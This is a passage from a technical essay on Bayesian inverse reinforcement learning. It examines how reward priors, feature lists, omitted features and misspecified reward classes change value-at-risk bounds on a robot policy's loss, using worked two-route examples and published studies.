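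| Gaussian process | Similar states have similar rewards | Very rare, relative to a scale the analyst sets |
| Prior on the demonstrator's skill | Skill is easier to judge than values | Improbable if the demonstrator sometimes accepts the cost |
| Learned from related tasks | People's preferences carry over | As common as the earlier tasks suggest |

### One demonstration under four priors

If the demonstrator is optimal, the policy that crosses a red cell to avoid three white ones has a 0.95-VaR of max(0, q − 3), where q is the 0.95 quantile of the prior restricted to r > 1.

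An exponential distribution with mean 1 keeps its shape after the restriction, so the quantile is 1 + ln 20 ≈ 4.0. For a uniform prior, the quantile is 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8 on the range 0 to 5 and 1 + 0.95 × 19 = 19.05 on the range 0 to 20. A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ratios, such as 1 to 2 and 2 to 4. On the range 0.1 to 10, its quantile is 10^0.95 ≈ 8.9.

| Prior on r | 0.95-VaR, in white-cell costs | Posterior mean of r | Probability that the loss is zero |
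|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 86% |
| Uniform, 0 to 5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 10 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 48% |
| Uniform, 0 to 20 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 11% |

Every row uses the same demonstration, but the largest bound is sixteen times the smallest. The policy is almost equally likely to make the right choice under the second and third priors. One bound is still more than three times the other, because the two distributions are similar in the middle but differ in the tail.

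The prior also changes which policy is best on average. The robot minimizes its expected loss by crossing the red cell if the posterior mean of r is below 3, and by taking the detour if the mean is above 3. The robot should therefore cross under the exponential prior and take the detour under the log-uniform prior and the wider uniform prior. Under the narrower uniform prior, the two routes are equally good.

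If a method decides when to stop asking for demonstrations, that decision also depends on the prior. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) choose the starting states from which an expert should demonstrate. They aim for a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is taken over the reward posterior, so the VaR at the 1 − δ quantile must be at most ε. If ε is two white-cell costs and δ is 0.05, the policy that crosses the red cell already meets this requirement under the first two priors in the table but fails it under the other two.

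The demonstration hardly helps the analyst choose among the four priors. Before the demonstration, the probability that red costs more than white is 37 percent under the exponential prior and 95 percent under the wider uniform prior. The observed choice is therefore 2.6 times as probable under the wider uniform prior as under the exponential prior, which is weak evidence for the wider uniform prior.

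### Several priors called uniform

The table includes two uniform priors because an analyst has to choose the range, and their bounds are 1.8 and 16.1. Methods that infer feature weights avoid choosing a range for r by fixing the overall size of the weights. Brown and Niekum set the sum of the absolute weights to 1, and Trinh and colleagues set the sum of the squared weights to 1. Uniform priors on these two sets give different bounds, although they may seem to express the same ignorance.

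Suppose the white and red cells have nonnegative cost weights a and b, and the demonstration shows that b is larger. The ratio b/a is the r of the example. If a + b = 1 and the prior is uniform, b is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The 0.95 quantile of b is 0.975, so a is 0.025, the ratio is 39 and the bound is 36 white-cell costs.

If a² + b² = 1, the weights lie on a quarter circle, and the ratio b/a is the tangent of an angle. The demonstration restricts the angle to between 45 and 90 degrees. The angle's 0.95 quantile is 87.75 degrees, whose tangent is about 25.5, so the bound is about 22.5. A uniform prior over the square in which both costs lie between 0 and 1 gives a ratio of 20 and a bound of 17.

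| Where the prior is uniform | 0.95 quantile of r | 0.95-VaR, in white-cell costs |
|---|---|---|
| Both costs between 0 and 1 | 20 | 17 |
| Sum of squared costs equal to 1 | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| Sum of absolute costs equal to 1 | 39 | 36 |

All three priors make very large values of the ratio r fairly probable, because r is enormous when the cost of a white cell is close to zero. The expected loss, measured in white-cell costs, is infinite under each prior. Few people who chose a uniform prior to avoid expressing an opinion would defend a 5 percent probability that one red cell is worse than 39 white ones.

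Independent Laplace weights with a common scale become uniform on Brown and Niekum's set when divided by the sum of their absolute values. Independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and a common variance become uniform on Trinh and colleagues' set when divided by the square root of their summed squares. Dividing two weights by the same number doesn't change their ratio, so 36 and 22.5 are also the bounds under Laplace and Gaussian priors on the two costs, whatever their scale, as long as the demonstrator is optimal. Adding features doesn't change either bound if those features don't affect either choice.

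These differences can look small, depending on the units of the bound. In Brown and Niekum's units, the loss is b − 3a, and the bound of 36 white-cell costs becomes 0.975 − 0.075 = 0.90. In the units of the quarter circle, the bound of 22.5 becomes 0.88. An analyst comparing 0.90 with 0.88 would wrongly conclude that the normalization hardly matters.

The normalized loss of Trinh and colleagues, which divides the policy loss by that of a random policy, gives even less information about the size of the loss. A robot that picks between the red cell and the detour at random loses, on average, half as much as one that always makes the wrong choice, so the normalized loss is 2 if r is above 3 and 0 if it is below. All four priors in the previous table give more than 5 percent probability to r above 3. They therefore all yield a normalized 0.95-VaR of exactly 2, since the normalization removes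 the size of the loss. A user who wants to know how large the loss could be needs the bound in a physical unit, such as white cells.

### Priors that give every policy equal weight

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli, examines a common default, the uniform prior over a cube in which the reward for each action in each state lies between −1 and 1. A flat prior over all real numbers doesn't work because the feasible set is unbounded and the averages diverge. Lazzati and Metelli ask how probable each policy is if the reward is drawn from this cube and the expert acts optimally. They argue that an uninformative prior should make all deterministic policies equally probable.

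A uniform prior over a cube of rewards can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. In the counterexample, an agent in state 1 can stay there or move to state 2, where it has two actions that both keep it there. There are four deterministic policies, so each would have probability 1/4 if the prior treated them equally. With a discount factor close to 1, only the long run matters. Staying in state 1 earns the same reward forever, while moving to state 2 lets the agent keep earning the better of two rewards. Each of the three independently drawn rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so staying is optimal with probability 1/3. The two policies that stay therefore get 1/6 each, and the two that leave get 1/3 each. The uniform prior favours policies that move to states with more actions, and the effect grows with the number of actions. If state 2 had nine actions, leaving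 would be optimal with probability 9/10.

For a softmax expert, a uniform prior over the cube has a different bias, towards indifference between actions. With one state, two actions and a confidence parameter of 1, Lazzati and Metelli find that this prior gives about 1.5 times as much weight to an expert who chooses each action equally often as to one who splits them one third to two thirds. This is because the difference between two uniform draws is most often close to zero. The prior also gives zero probability to any expert with this confidence parameter who picks the better action more than 88 percent of the time, because the two actions' rewards can differ by at most 2.

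To remove the bias, they describe each reward by the functions V and A from the formula for the feasible set, adding a discount factor and letting π, the policy that is optimal under the reward, take the expert's place. Their prior is uniform over all rewards for which V lies between −C₁k_π and C₁k_π and no A exceeds C₂. With S states, n actions in each and a matrix P_π of transition probabilities under π, the rewards that make π optimal occupy a volume of

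|det(I − γP_π)| · (2C₁k_π)^S · C₂^(S(n−1))

The determinant |det(I − γP_π)|, which differs between policies, measures how much the formula stretches or shrinks volumes when it turns V and A into rewards. Setting k_π = |det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/S) cancels it, so every deterministic policy has the same volume and the same prior probability. A similar construction works for softmax experts if every action has a minimum probability and the limit on A is wide enough.

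The prior also gives a simple formula for the reward centroid, the average reward over the feasible set, which is used to choose a policy. For an optimal expert, and after rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action in a visited state, 0 for any other action there, and 1/n for every action in an unvisited state. For a softmax expert who visits every state, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability to that of the most frequent action. The centroid can be computed without sampling, from a record of which actions the expert took in which states.

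Planning with these centroids mostly means repeating the expert's actions. In simulations on a grid of 100 cells, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of each arrow action in the new environment, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies still tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. In a state without demonstrations, the centroid for an optimal expert would assign the same reward to entering a red cell and taking a detour. The centroid doesn't use features, so the expert's behavior at one red cell doesn't affect the rewards at another.

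Giving policies equal weight helps less than it seems to when computing a bound, because it only sets the factor P(π_R), which demonstrations revise anyway except in states the expert never visits. The limits C₁ and C₂ determine the distribution inside the feasible set. Suppose the expert has visited every state, and the evaluated policy departs from the expert's action once and then follows the expert. The loss is A(s, a), which is uniform between 0 and C₂ under this prior, so the 0.95-VaR is 0.95 · C₂. The paper's suggested C₂ is at least (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which makes the paper's set large enough to contain the whole cube. At γ = 0.9 that minimum is 19, which gives a bound of 18.05. Doubling C₂ would double the bound, even though the prior would still treat every policy equally.

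### Whether a prior can be neutral everywhere

Lazzati and Metelli also prove that their priors can become biased again when the environment changes. They construct the prior for a world where state 1 has two actions, state 2 has one, and no action changes the state. In the new world, the second action in state 1 leads to state 2 instead. With little discounting, the first action is best in state 1 if its reward exceeds the reward in state 2.

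The original world treats the two actions in state 1 symmetrically. The better action's reward is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the other's is lower by up to C₂. The reward in state 2 is also uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The first action is the worse one half the time, so its reward tends to be lower than state 2's. The paper's formulas imply that leaving state 1 is optimal with probability 60 percent if C₂ = 1 and 67 percent if C₂ = 2, and that this probability approaches 75 percent as C₂ grows.

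The two-route example shows why no prior can be neutral for every deployment. Suppose the robot can avoid a red cell by a detour of three white cells at one location and six at another. A prior gives both policies equal weight at the first location if r is as likely to be below 3 as above it, and at the second if r is as likely to be below 6 as above it. A prior can satisfy both conditions only if it gives no probability to values between 3 and 6, which is itself a strong assumption about red cells.

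Averaging over environments partly avoids this problem. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the transition probabilities are uniformly random, the ordinary cube gives each deterministic policy the same weight on average. The result does not hold for softmax experts, and analysts usually study a particular hospital or road network rather than a random one.

Another candidate is Jeffreys's rule, a standard statistical method that derives the prior from how much the data can reveal about each parameter value. It gives equivalent answers whether the analyst works with r, its logarithm or an angle, so it would settle which of the uniform priors to use. But if the demonstrator is optimal, the data can't distinguish between values of r above 1, so the rule has no basis for a prior there. With a softmax demonstrator in the two-route example, the prior falls off roughly as exp(−c(r − 1)/2) for large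 r. Doubling the demonstrator's assumed reliability would then halve the length of the tail, even though greater reliability is no reason to think that a person minds red cells less.

An analyst could also accept a different prior for each environment, as Lazzati and Metelli do. They use the prior to average over the feasible set and explicitly do not assume that the expert's reward came from it. That is a reasonable way to choose a policy, but it doesn't support a probabilistic bound. A 0.95-VaR is a claim about how probable certain rewards are, and the probability that a person would rather cross ten white cells than one red one can't depend on which environment the robot will enter next.

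### Informative priors

If every prior expresses some opinion, the analyst may as well choose one they can defend. Hospital staff know before seeing any demonstration that dropping a patient is far worse than taking ten seconds longer, and that leaving a blanket slightly crooked is not. A prior that reflects this knowledge lowers the bound by removing rewards that nobody holds but to which a uniform prior over weights would give substantial probability. In the two-route example, an analyst with good grounds for the exponential prior gets a bound of 1.0, while one who defaults to uniform weights gets 36 and might reject a good policy.

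Structural knowledge can also help. Ramachandran and Amir tested this in simulated adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards. Many details of the state, such as whether a particular door is locked, don't affect the reward, so they used a prior under which states that differ in one detail tend to have similar rewards. This prior did better than their uninformed priors, but the comparison was of the quality of the learned reward, which doesn't show whether such a prior gives a sound upper tail.

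A prior concentrated on the wrong values can make the bound too small. Coverage is the share of cases in which the bound is at least as large as the true policy loss. In the two-route example, it equals the probability that the true r lies below the quantile the analyst used. The next table gives each bound's coverage when the true costs among demonstrators who prefer white follow one of the other distributions.

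| Prior the analyst assumes | True r exponential, mean 1 | True r uniform, 0 to 5 | True r log-uniform, 0.1 to 10 | True r uniform, 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 95% | 75% | 60% | 16% |
| Uniform, 0 to 5 | 98% | 95% | 68% | 20% |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 10 | Almost 100% | 100% | 95% | 42% |
| Uniform, 0 to 20 | Almost 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

If the prior's tail is too short, the coverage of a nominal 95 percent bound can fall to 16 percent, and if the demonstrator is optimal, no amount of further data would reveal the problem. A tail that is too long makes the bounds conservative, and they may be so high that they rule out every available policy. Which error is worse depends on what happens after a policy is rejected. A long tail does little harm if the robot can then ask for a more informative demonstration, for instance at a place with a longer detour.

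Priors that shrink weights towards zero, such as a Gaussian or Laplace prior, call for particular caution in safety work. The features behind a serious loss are often rare in demonstrations because competent people avoid the hazard, so the demonstrations give little evidence of how bad it is. The usual argument for these priors is that most features hardly matter, which may be true on average, but the priors also make a very large penalty for the hazard improbable. An analyst can give hazard-related features a separate prior with a longer tail.

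It also helps to state an informative prior as a trade-off, because few people can say whether a weight of 0.975 is plausible. A ward nurse, for example, can say how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fall. The analyst can then choose a prior whose 0.95 quantile matches the answer and compute the bound it implies before collecting any demonstrations. If people who know the task find that bound absurdly low or high, the analyst should reconsider the prior.

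## Choosing reward features and allowing for missing ones

A prior over weights has meaning only once the analyst has chosen the features that the weights multiply. The hospital robot's reward could be a weighted sum of lifting time, pressure on the patient's back and the bed's tilt, or it could leave out the tilt. This choice determines which differences between states can affect the loss. Even with a fixed list of features, changing the units of one feature can change the bound.

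### What the feature list decides

Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and Brown and Niekum make the same assumption. Two states with the same feature values therefore have the same reward under every weight vector. Two policies with the same expected feature counts also have the same loss under every weight vector, so neither the prior nor the demonstrations can separate the policies.

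Arora and Doshi (2018) write in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the accuracy of IRL depends on a feature list that covers every aspect of the expert's reward and represents each one separately. In their example of a car merging onto a busy freeway, rewarding the car for matching the traffic's speed captures part of a good merge but ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind. A single feature for the distance to the nearest car would cover both gaps but give them the same weight, although a driver may care more about one than the other. Real tasks can need many features. Arora and Doshi cite a project that learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

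The units of the features matter too. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee limits a policy's loss to the distance d between its feature counts and the expert's, provided the weights are not too large. Neu and Szepesvári, in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012), object that this assumes the analyst already knows the right scale for every feature. In their counterexample there are two features with true scales λ₁ and λ₂, and the policy's return divided by the expert's is

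1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · d/m

where m is the expert's count of the second feature. With d = 0.01 and m = 1, the policy earns 99 percent of the expert's return if the two scales are equal. If the first feature really matters a thousand times as much as its units suggest, the ratio is −9, even though the feature counts still look almost identical.

In a Bayesian method, rescaling a feature changes the prior. In the two-route example, the policy crosses one red cell to avoid three white ones. Its bound is 36 white-cell costs if the prior is uniform over nonnegative cost weights that sum to 1, and each colour feature equals 1 in a cell of its colour and 0 elsewhere. If the red feature instead equals k in a red cell, perhaps because a camera reports colour on a different scale, the cost of a red cell is k times the red weight. The 0.95 quantile of r then becomes 20 + 19k, and the bound becomes 17 + 19k.

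Redundant features also change the prior. If every red cell is slippery and the analyst includes both properties as features, the penalty for a red cell is the sum of two weights, which makes large penalties more probable. The table shows these effects for an optimal demonstrator, and the effect of adding a noise feature that equals 1 only in the red cell at the detour.

| Features | 0.95-VaR, in white-cell costs |
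|---|---|
| White and red | 36 |
| White and red, with red measured as 0.1 | 18.9 |
| White and red, with red measured as 10 | 207 |
| White, red and slippery, where every red cell is slippery | 48.8 |
| White, red and noise, where only the red cell at the detour is noisy | 75 |

The first four rows describe the same possible costs. An analyst can avoid the differences between them by putting the prior directly on r, the cost of a red cell relative to a white one, and deriving the prior on the weights from that. In the last row, by contrast, the new feature enlarges the hypothesis class. The demonstration gives no information about the cost of noise, so the bound has to allow for it. Leaving the feature out would make the bound smaller without any evidence that noise is harmless.

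### The cost of an omitted feature

Suppose the true reward R* is not a weighted sum of the features, but some weighted sum R_w comes within ε of it in every state. If we replace one reward with the other, the return of any policy changes by at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ)

Moving from R_w to R* can raise the best available return by at most ε/(1−γ), and it can lower the evaluated policy's return by at most the same amount. Therefore

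loss(π, R*) ≤ loss(π, R_w) + 2ε/(1−γ)

Even a small ε can add a lot to the bound. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum used a discount factor of 0.9 and eight features whose absolute weights sum to 1, so the average absolute weight is 0.125. An error of ε = 0.05 is less than half that average, but it allows an extra loss of 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1.0. For policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the published 0.95-VaR bound after nine demonstrations was 0.13, so the allowance for missing features would be more than seven times the bound.

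The inequality is only slightly pessimistic, as an example shows. A robot at a fork can enter either of two endless corridors, one quiet and one noisy, whose cells have identical features. The true reward is 0.05 above the weighted sum in the quiet corridor and 0.05 below it in the noisy one. The corridors are equally good under the weighted sum, so a policy that enters the noisy one has no loss by that measure. But its true loss is 0.1 per step from the second step onwards, which comes to 0.9 after discounting.

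If the analyst can name and measure the omitted property, a sharper limit is available. Let the property cost u each time the robot meets it, and let μ be the evaluated policy's expected discounted number of meetings. The best policy can at most avoid the property altogether, so if R_w has the correct weights on the other features,

loss(π, R*) ≤ loss(π, R_w) + u·μ

A policy that spends 2 percent of its steps in a noisy area has μ = 0.02/(1−0.9) = 0.2. If u = 0.1, the extra loss is at most 0.02, while the general inequality with ε = 0.1 allows 2.0. A hazard that the evaluated policy almost never encounters therefore adds little to the bound, even if the penalty per encounter is uncertain.

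### When the posterior is far from the best approximation

Adding 2ε/(1−γ) to the usual VaR can fail to correct for a missing feature. The inequality concerns the loss under the weighted sum close to the true reward, but the VaR depends on the posterior, which may give that sum little or no probability. Bayesian inference favours weights that explain the demonstrator's choices, and when a feature is missing, these weights may differ from the ones that best approximate the reward.

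In the two-route example, the white-cell cost is fixed at 1 and r has a uniform prior between 0 and 20. The first demonstration shows that r is above 1. In a second demonstration, the demonstrator crosses one red cell instead of twelve white cells beside a loud machine. The true cost of a red cell is 17, and the noise adds 0.5 to the cost of each of those white cells. The demonstrator is right to cross the red cell, since 17 is less than 12 × 1.5 = 18.

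An analyst whose features are only red and white concludes that r is below 12. The posterior is uniform between 1 and 12, so its 0.95 quantile is 11.45, and the loss bound for the policy that crosses a red cell to avoid three quiet white ones is 11.45 − 3 = 8.45. The policy's true loss is 17 − 3 = 14. The weighted sum with r = 17 is never wrong by more than 0.5 per cell, so the undiscounted allowance is 0.5 for each of the four cells on the two routes, or 2 in total. Adding it raises the bound to 10.45, which is still below the true loss. The weighted sum with r = 17 would have justified the allowance, but it has zero posterior probability because it predicts the wrong choice beside the machine.

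The two demonstrations give this analyst no sign that a feature is missing, because any r between 1 and 12 explains both choices perfectly. Other omissions do affect behaviour in ways that can be detected, for example when a demonstrator makes choices that no weighting of the features can explain, but the analyst cannot count on seeing such evidence.

The demonstrations also cannot always reveal ε. If the machine was off during every demonstration, the demonstrator would have acted the same way whether noise did not matter to them or mattered as much as fifty white cells. The size of ε is then an assumption about the demonstrator's values, like the upper tail of the reward prior.

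The inference can include that assumption by giving each cell an extra cost that the features do not explain, with its own prior, so that the posterior allows for missing features. The resulting bound depends on how strongly the analyst thinks these extra costs are correlated. Suppose each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. If they are independent, they largely cancel over the twelve white cells, and the bound rises only from 8.45 to about 9.4, before allowing for extra costs at the new location. If the extra costs of the twelve cells rise and fall together, as they would beside a machine, the bound rises to about 13.5, close to the true loss of 14. Independence would be a poor default, because missing properties such as noise, heat or poor lighting usually affect neighbouring cells alike.

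### A driving task without collisions

The effect of omitting a feature is easy to see in Brown and Niekum's driving task, because its reward has only six features. The simulated highway has three lanes, and the car can also drive off the road on either side. The car moves faster than the traffic and must change lanes to avoid other cars, which appear at random. It can move one lane left, move one lane right or stay in its lane.

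The state consists of twelve binary variables. Five indicate the car's lane, counting the two off-road strips as lanes. Three show whether it is colliding with, tailgating or trailing another car. The other four show whether moving into each adjacent lane would lead to a collision or to tailgating. The reward uses only the five lane indicators and the collision indicator. The analyst does not have the transition probabilities, so the method estimates the Q-values by trial and error, using the standard technique of Q-learning.

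Without the collision feature, the reward would depend only on the lane indicators. Two policies that spend the same discounted time in each lane would then have the same loss under every sampled reward, even if one changed lanes only when there was room and the other hit a car whenever it changed lanes. This follows from the reward formula, though Brown and Niekum did not run the task without the collision feature.

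Without the collision feature, swerves around other cars in the demonstration, a single run of 100 state-action pairs, would also look like additional random lane changes. The simplest explanation would then be that the three highway lanes are about equally good and driving off the road is worse. If the posterior settled on the lanes being exactly equal and off-road driving being worse, every policy that stays on the highway would have zero loss, including the policy that tries to hit cars, which got a bound of 2.44 when collisions were among the features. More demonstrations of careful driving would only strengthen the inference that the three lanes are equal.

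The published version has a milder omission of the same kind, since its state includes tailgating but its reward does not. A policy that follows other cars closely therefore gets the same reward as one that keeps its distance, if both have the same lane use and collisions. Whether this matters depends on the demonstrator, but a passenger who dislikes tailgating would suffer a loss that the bound cannot include.

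### A longer list of features

The simplest protection is to include features that might matter as well as those that probably do. Brown did this in a task where a robot learns to place a vase on a table. If the demonstrator puts the vase in the middle, the reason could be that the middle is best, that any free spot will do or that the vase should stand near a particular object. The reward for placing the vase at position x is

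R(x) = Σ wᵢ · exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖²/σᵢ²)

Each term is a smooth bump of reward centred at cᵢ, and σᵢ sets its width. Brown centred one bump on each object, but these bumps alone could not represent a preference for a fixed position on the table. He therefore added nine bumps at evenly spaced positions, which makes 13 features when there are four objects. The robot can then consider whether the demonstrator prefers a position relative to the objects or a fixed position on the table, and ask for a demonstration with the objects in new positions.

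A longer list of features usually requires more demonstrations, because each added feature has another unknown weight. In the table for the two-route example, the bound rises from 36 to 75 when the new feature is included but no demonstration involves it. An analyst who sees that increase may ask for a demonstration involving noise, which they would have had no reason to request with the shorter list.

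### Gaussian process rewards

Even with the right features, a weighted sum may combine them wrongly. Levine, Koltun and Popović's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* uses a driving task in which the car should go fast where possible but slow down near the police. A weighted sum of speed and closeness to the police gives extra speed the same value everywhere, so it cannot reward speeding on an empty road and penalize it beside a police car unless the analyst adds a feature for the combination.

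Their method instead treats the reward as an unknown smooth function of the features, with a Gaussian process prior. The prior covariance between the rewards of two states with feature values x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = β · exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

The number β sets the overall variance of the reward, and λⱼ sets how quickly the reward can change with feature j. If λⱼ = 0, the feature is irrelevant. The method learns these numbers together with the rewards at a set of reference points, then fills in the reward everywhere else. In the driving task with human demonstrations, it recovered the penalty for speeding near the police, which the earlier methods in the comparison did not capture accurately. On a grid of coloured objects where only two colours mattered, adding irrelevant colours also reduced its performance less than that of the earlier methods.

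This relaxes the assumption of a weighted sum, but the reward is still a function of the supplied features. If collisions are missing from those features, no smooth function of the lane indicators can replace them. The smoothness assumption can also be wrong near a sharp boundary, such as the edge of a staircase.

Levine and colleagues find that the states visited in the demonstrations often work well as reference points. But a competent demonstrator never enters a hazardous state, so none of these points would lie in one. If the learned λ for the hazard feature is close to zero, the method gives the hazard much the same reward as similar safe states. If λ is large, the reward there falls back towards the prior mean, which is usually zero. A severe penalty does not emerge easily in either case, so an analyst computing a bound should add reference points inside the hazard. The analyst also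 needs samples from the posterior over reward functions, because a VaR cannot be computed from the method's single best estimate.

### Features learned before inference

Bayesian REX, which infers rewards from ranked demonstrations, learns its features from images of Atari games. Brown and colleagues train a neural network to turn each image into 64 numbers, which serve as the reward features. The network has to use those numbers for several tasks that need no knowledge of the game score:

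- identify which action was taken between two consecutive states
- predict the next state from the current state and action
- estimate how much time separates two states in a demonstration
- reconstruct the image.

The researchers chose these tasks because each requires different information. The movement of the player's own piece may be enough to identify the action, while predicting the next state requires information about short-term changes elsewhere on the screen, and estimating elapsed time requires signs of progress. The researchers also trained the network to predict the rankings of the demonstrations. A network trained on rankings alone could overfit to the few available comparisons and miss things that affect the true reward. In their tests, training on both the tasks and the rankings worked better than training on either alone.

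This approach assumes that the features that help with these tasks also capture what the demonstrator cares about. An object that covers only a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction error, even if touching it ends the game. The training images also come from the demonstrations, so the network may have no useful representation of events that never occurred in them.

A missing feature can be hard to tell from an uncertain weight. In the game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out layers of bricks, a policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, while the best demonstration had scored 32. Yet the 5th percentile of the trained policy's predicted return was −370, compared with 1.0 for a policy that never released the ball and scored nothing. Brown and colleagues suggest that, because no demonstration had reached the upper layers, the rankings could not rule out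 a reward for hitting only the lower bricks. When they added one ranked run of each policy and repeated the sampling, the 5th percentile rose to 289 for the trained policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. The features could therefore separate the two policies, and the uncertainty had been in the weights. No additional ranking could have separated the policies if their feature counts had been the same.

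Brown's 2020 dissertation describes the Bayesian REX bounds as "only safe with respect to the assumptions that we make", namely that pre-training has produced good features, that the sampler explores the posterior quickly and that the preferences over demonstrations are accurate. The dissertation calls recognizing inadequate features "a challenging problem with very few proposed solutions" and leaves open what a robot should do once it has recognized them.

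### Features elicited from people

People who know the task can supply features that neither the analyst nor a network would find. For example, a nurse might point out that patients with a drip must not be turned to one side, a rule that a few demonstrations with patients without a drip would not reveal. When a feature is hard to describe, a person can guide a robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is absent, and a network can learn a function that decreases along such paths.

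This approach assumes that people can recognize what matters to them and that the resulting measurement is correct. Experts often leave out what they consider obvious, such as not dropping the patient. A measurement can also be wrong outside the situations people used to teach it. If people taught a function for "too close to the patient's face" with the patient lying down, it may give the wrong value once the patient sits up. The omitted-feature inequality still applies, but ε now includes the error in the measured feature multiplied by that feature's weight.

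A language model can draft a list of candidate features from a written description of the task. This can catch obvious omissions with little effort, but if the description doesn't mention the loud machine, the model is unlikely to propose a feature for it. A proposed name such as "patient comfort" also becomes a feature only when someone specifies how to compute it from the state. The analyst must also set a prior for each new weight, and duplicates such as "comfort" and "absence of pain" would shift the prior in the same way as listing both "red" and "slippery".

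One way to find missing features is to show a person or a model two states that look different but have identical feature values, and ask whether they prefer one. This may be more productive than asking "what else matters?", which is very open-ended. Any preference between the two states identifies a difference that the current hypothesis class cannot represent. In the driving task, both states could show the car in the same lane without a collision, but at a safe distance from the car ahead in one and almost touching its bumper in the other.

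## Testing whether the reward class can explain the demonstrations

Questions about pairs of states help only if someone thinks of the right pair. Sometimes the demonstrations show that a feature is missing, because no reward in the hypothesis class explains what the demonstrator did. The reward posterior does not reveal this, because Bayes' rule compares the rewards in the class with one another and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, even if all of them explain the demonstrations badly.

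### A confident posterior over wrong rewards

In the two-route example, suppose the demonstrator walks over six white cells to avoid one red cell, and later crosses one red cell to avoid four white cells beside a loud machine. The true cost of a red cell is 7, and the noise adds 1 to the cost of each of the four white cells. Both choices are correct, because the first route costs 6 instead of 7 and the second costs 7 instead of 8. An analyst whose only features are red and white concludes that r is above 6 from the first choice and below 4 from the second.

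If the analyst assumes an optimal demonstrator, every r has zero likelihood and the calculation fails, which at least exposes the problem. A softmax model gives every choice a positive probability, so the calculation still produces a posterior. At c = 10, the two choices have a joint probability of about 2 in a billion for r between 4 and 6, and even less outside that range. With a flat prior, normalizing these probabilities gives a posterior that is nearly uniform between 4 and 6. Its 0.95 quantile is 5.9, so the policy that crosses a red cell to avoid three quiet white ones gets a bound of 2.9, although the policy's true loss is 4.

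Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that a Bayesian posterior can give probability only to hypotheses that had some under the prior. If the truth is not among them, more data concentrate the posterior on the hypotheses that predict the data best, which may still be far off on the quantity of interest.

They also warn that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is not an easy fix. The analyst would have to specify how probable the demonstrations are under a reward that nobody has described. Suppose the analyst gives this hypothesis a prior probability of 1 percent, assumes that each option in a choice has a probability of one half under it, and spreads the other 99 percent uniformly over r between 0 and 20. After the two choices, the hypothesis has a probability of 14 percent if c = 1 and almost 100 percent if c = 10. It also implies no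 particular policy loss, so a bound cannot take it into account.

### Estimating the fit along with the reward

Andreea Bobu and her co-authors developed a method that estimates how well the class explains a person's input and learns less when the fit is poor. It infers the confidence parameter together with the reward weights. With the best value of r, the two choices above have a joint probability of 0.07 at c = 1 but 0.25 at c = 0, so the best estimate is that the demonstrator chose at random. At c = 0 every r predicts the choices equally well, so the posterior over r stays at the prior.

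Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply this to demonstrations as follows.

1. Choose a grid of weight vectors and confidence values. They used 19 weight vectors of length 1 and nine confidence values from 0.01 to 100, all with equal prior probability.
2. For each combination, compute the probability of the demonstrated trajectory, which is proportional to exp(−c·cost). The cost is the weighted sum of the trajectory's features, and a set of 1,500 sampled trajectories stands in for everything the person could have done.
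3. Multiply by the prior and rescale.
4. Find the most probable confidence value for each weight vector. If all of these fall below a threshold, no reward in the class explains the input well.

In the last case the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or carry on with a posterior averaged over c. With that posterior, input that the reward class explains badly hardly changes the weights. All the weight vectors need the same norm so that their confidence values can be compared.

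This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing its arm. For such corrections, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, estimate the confidence parameter from wasted effort. Let u be the person's push, with k components. The push changes the features of the robot's planned path, for example by bringing a cup closer to the table. A solver finds u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is then

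ĉ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down and wastes little effort, so ĉ is high. Someone who wants the cup further from their body pushes sideways, which may lower the cup by accident. A much smaller downward push would have lowered it just as far, so ĉ is low.

The robot converts ĉ into a probability p that its known features explain the push, and updates its weights by

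new weights = old weights − α·p·(change in features)

where α sets the speed of learning. At p = 1 this is the ordinary update, and at p = 0 the weights stay the same. (In the full formula, p also depends on the feature change itself.) To learn how ĉ relates to p, the researchers used trials in which they had told people what to correct, so they knew whether the feature was on the robot's list. A hospital could run such trials only for features that someone had already thought of.

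### Experiments on a seven-joint arm

In the test with demonstrations, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distances from the table and the laptop. Bobu and colleagues ran the inference on each demonstration alone and then on all 12 together.

| Instruction to participants | Is the feature on the robot's list? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
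|---|---|---|---|
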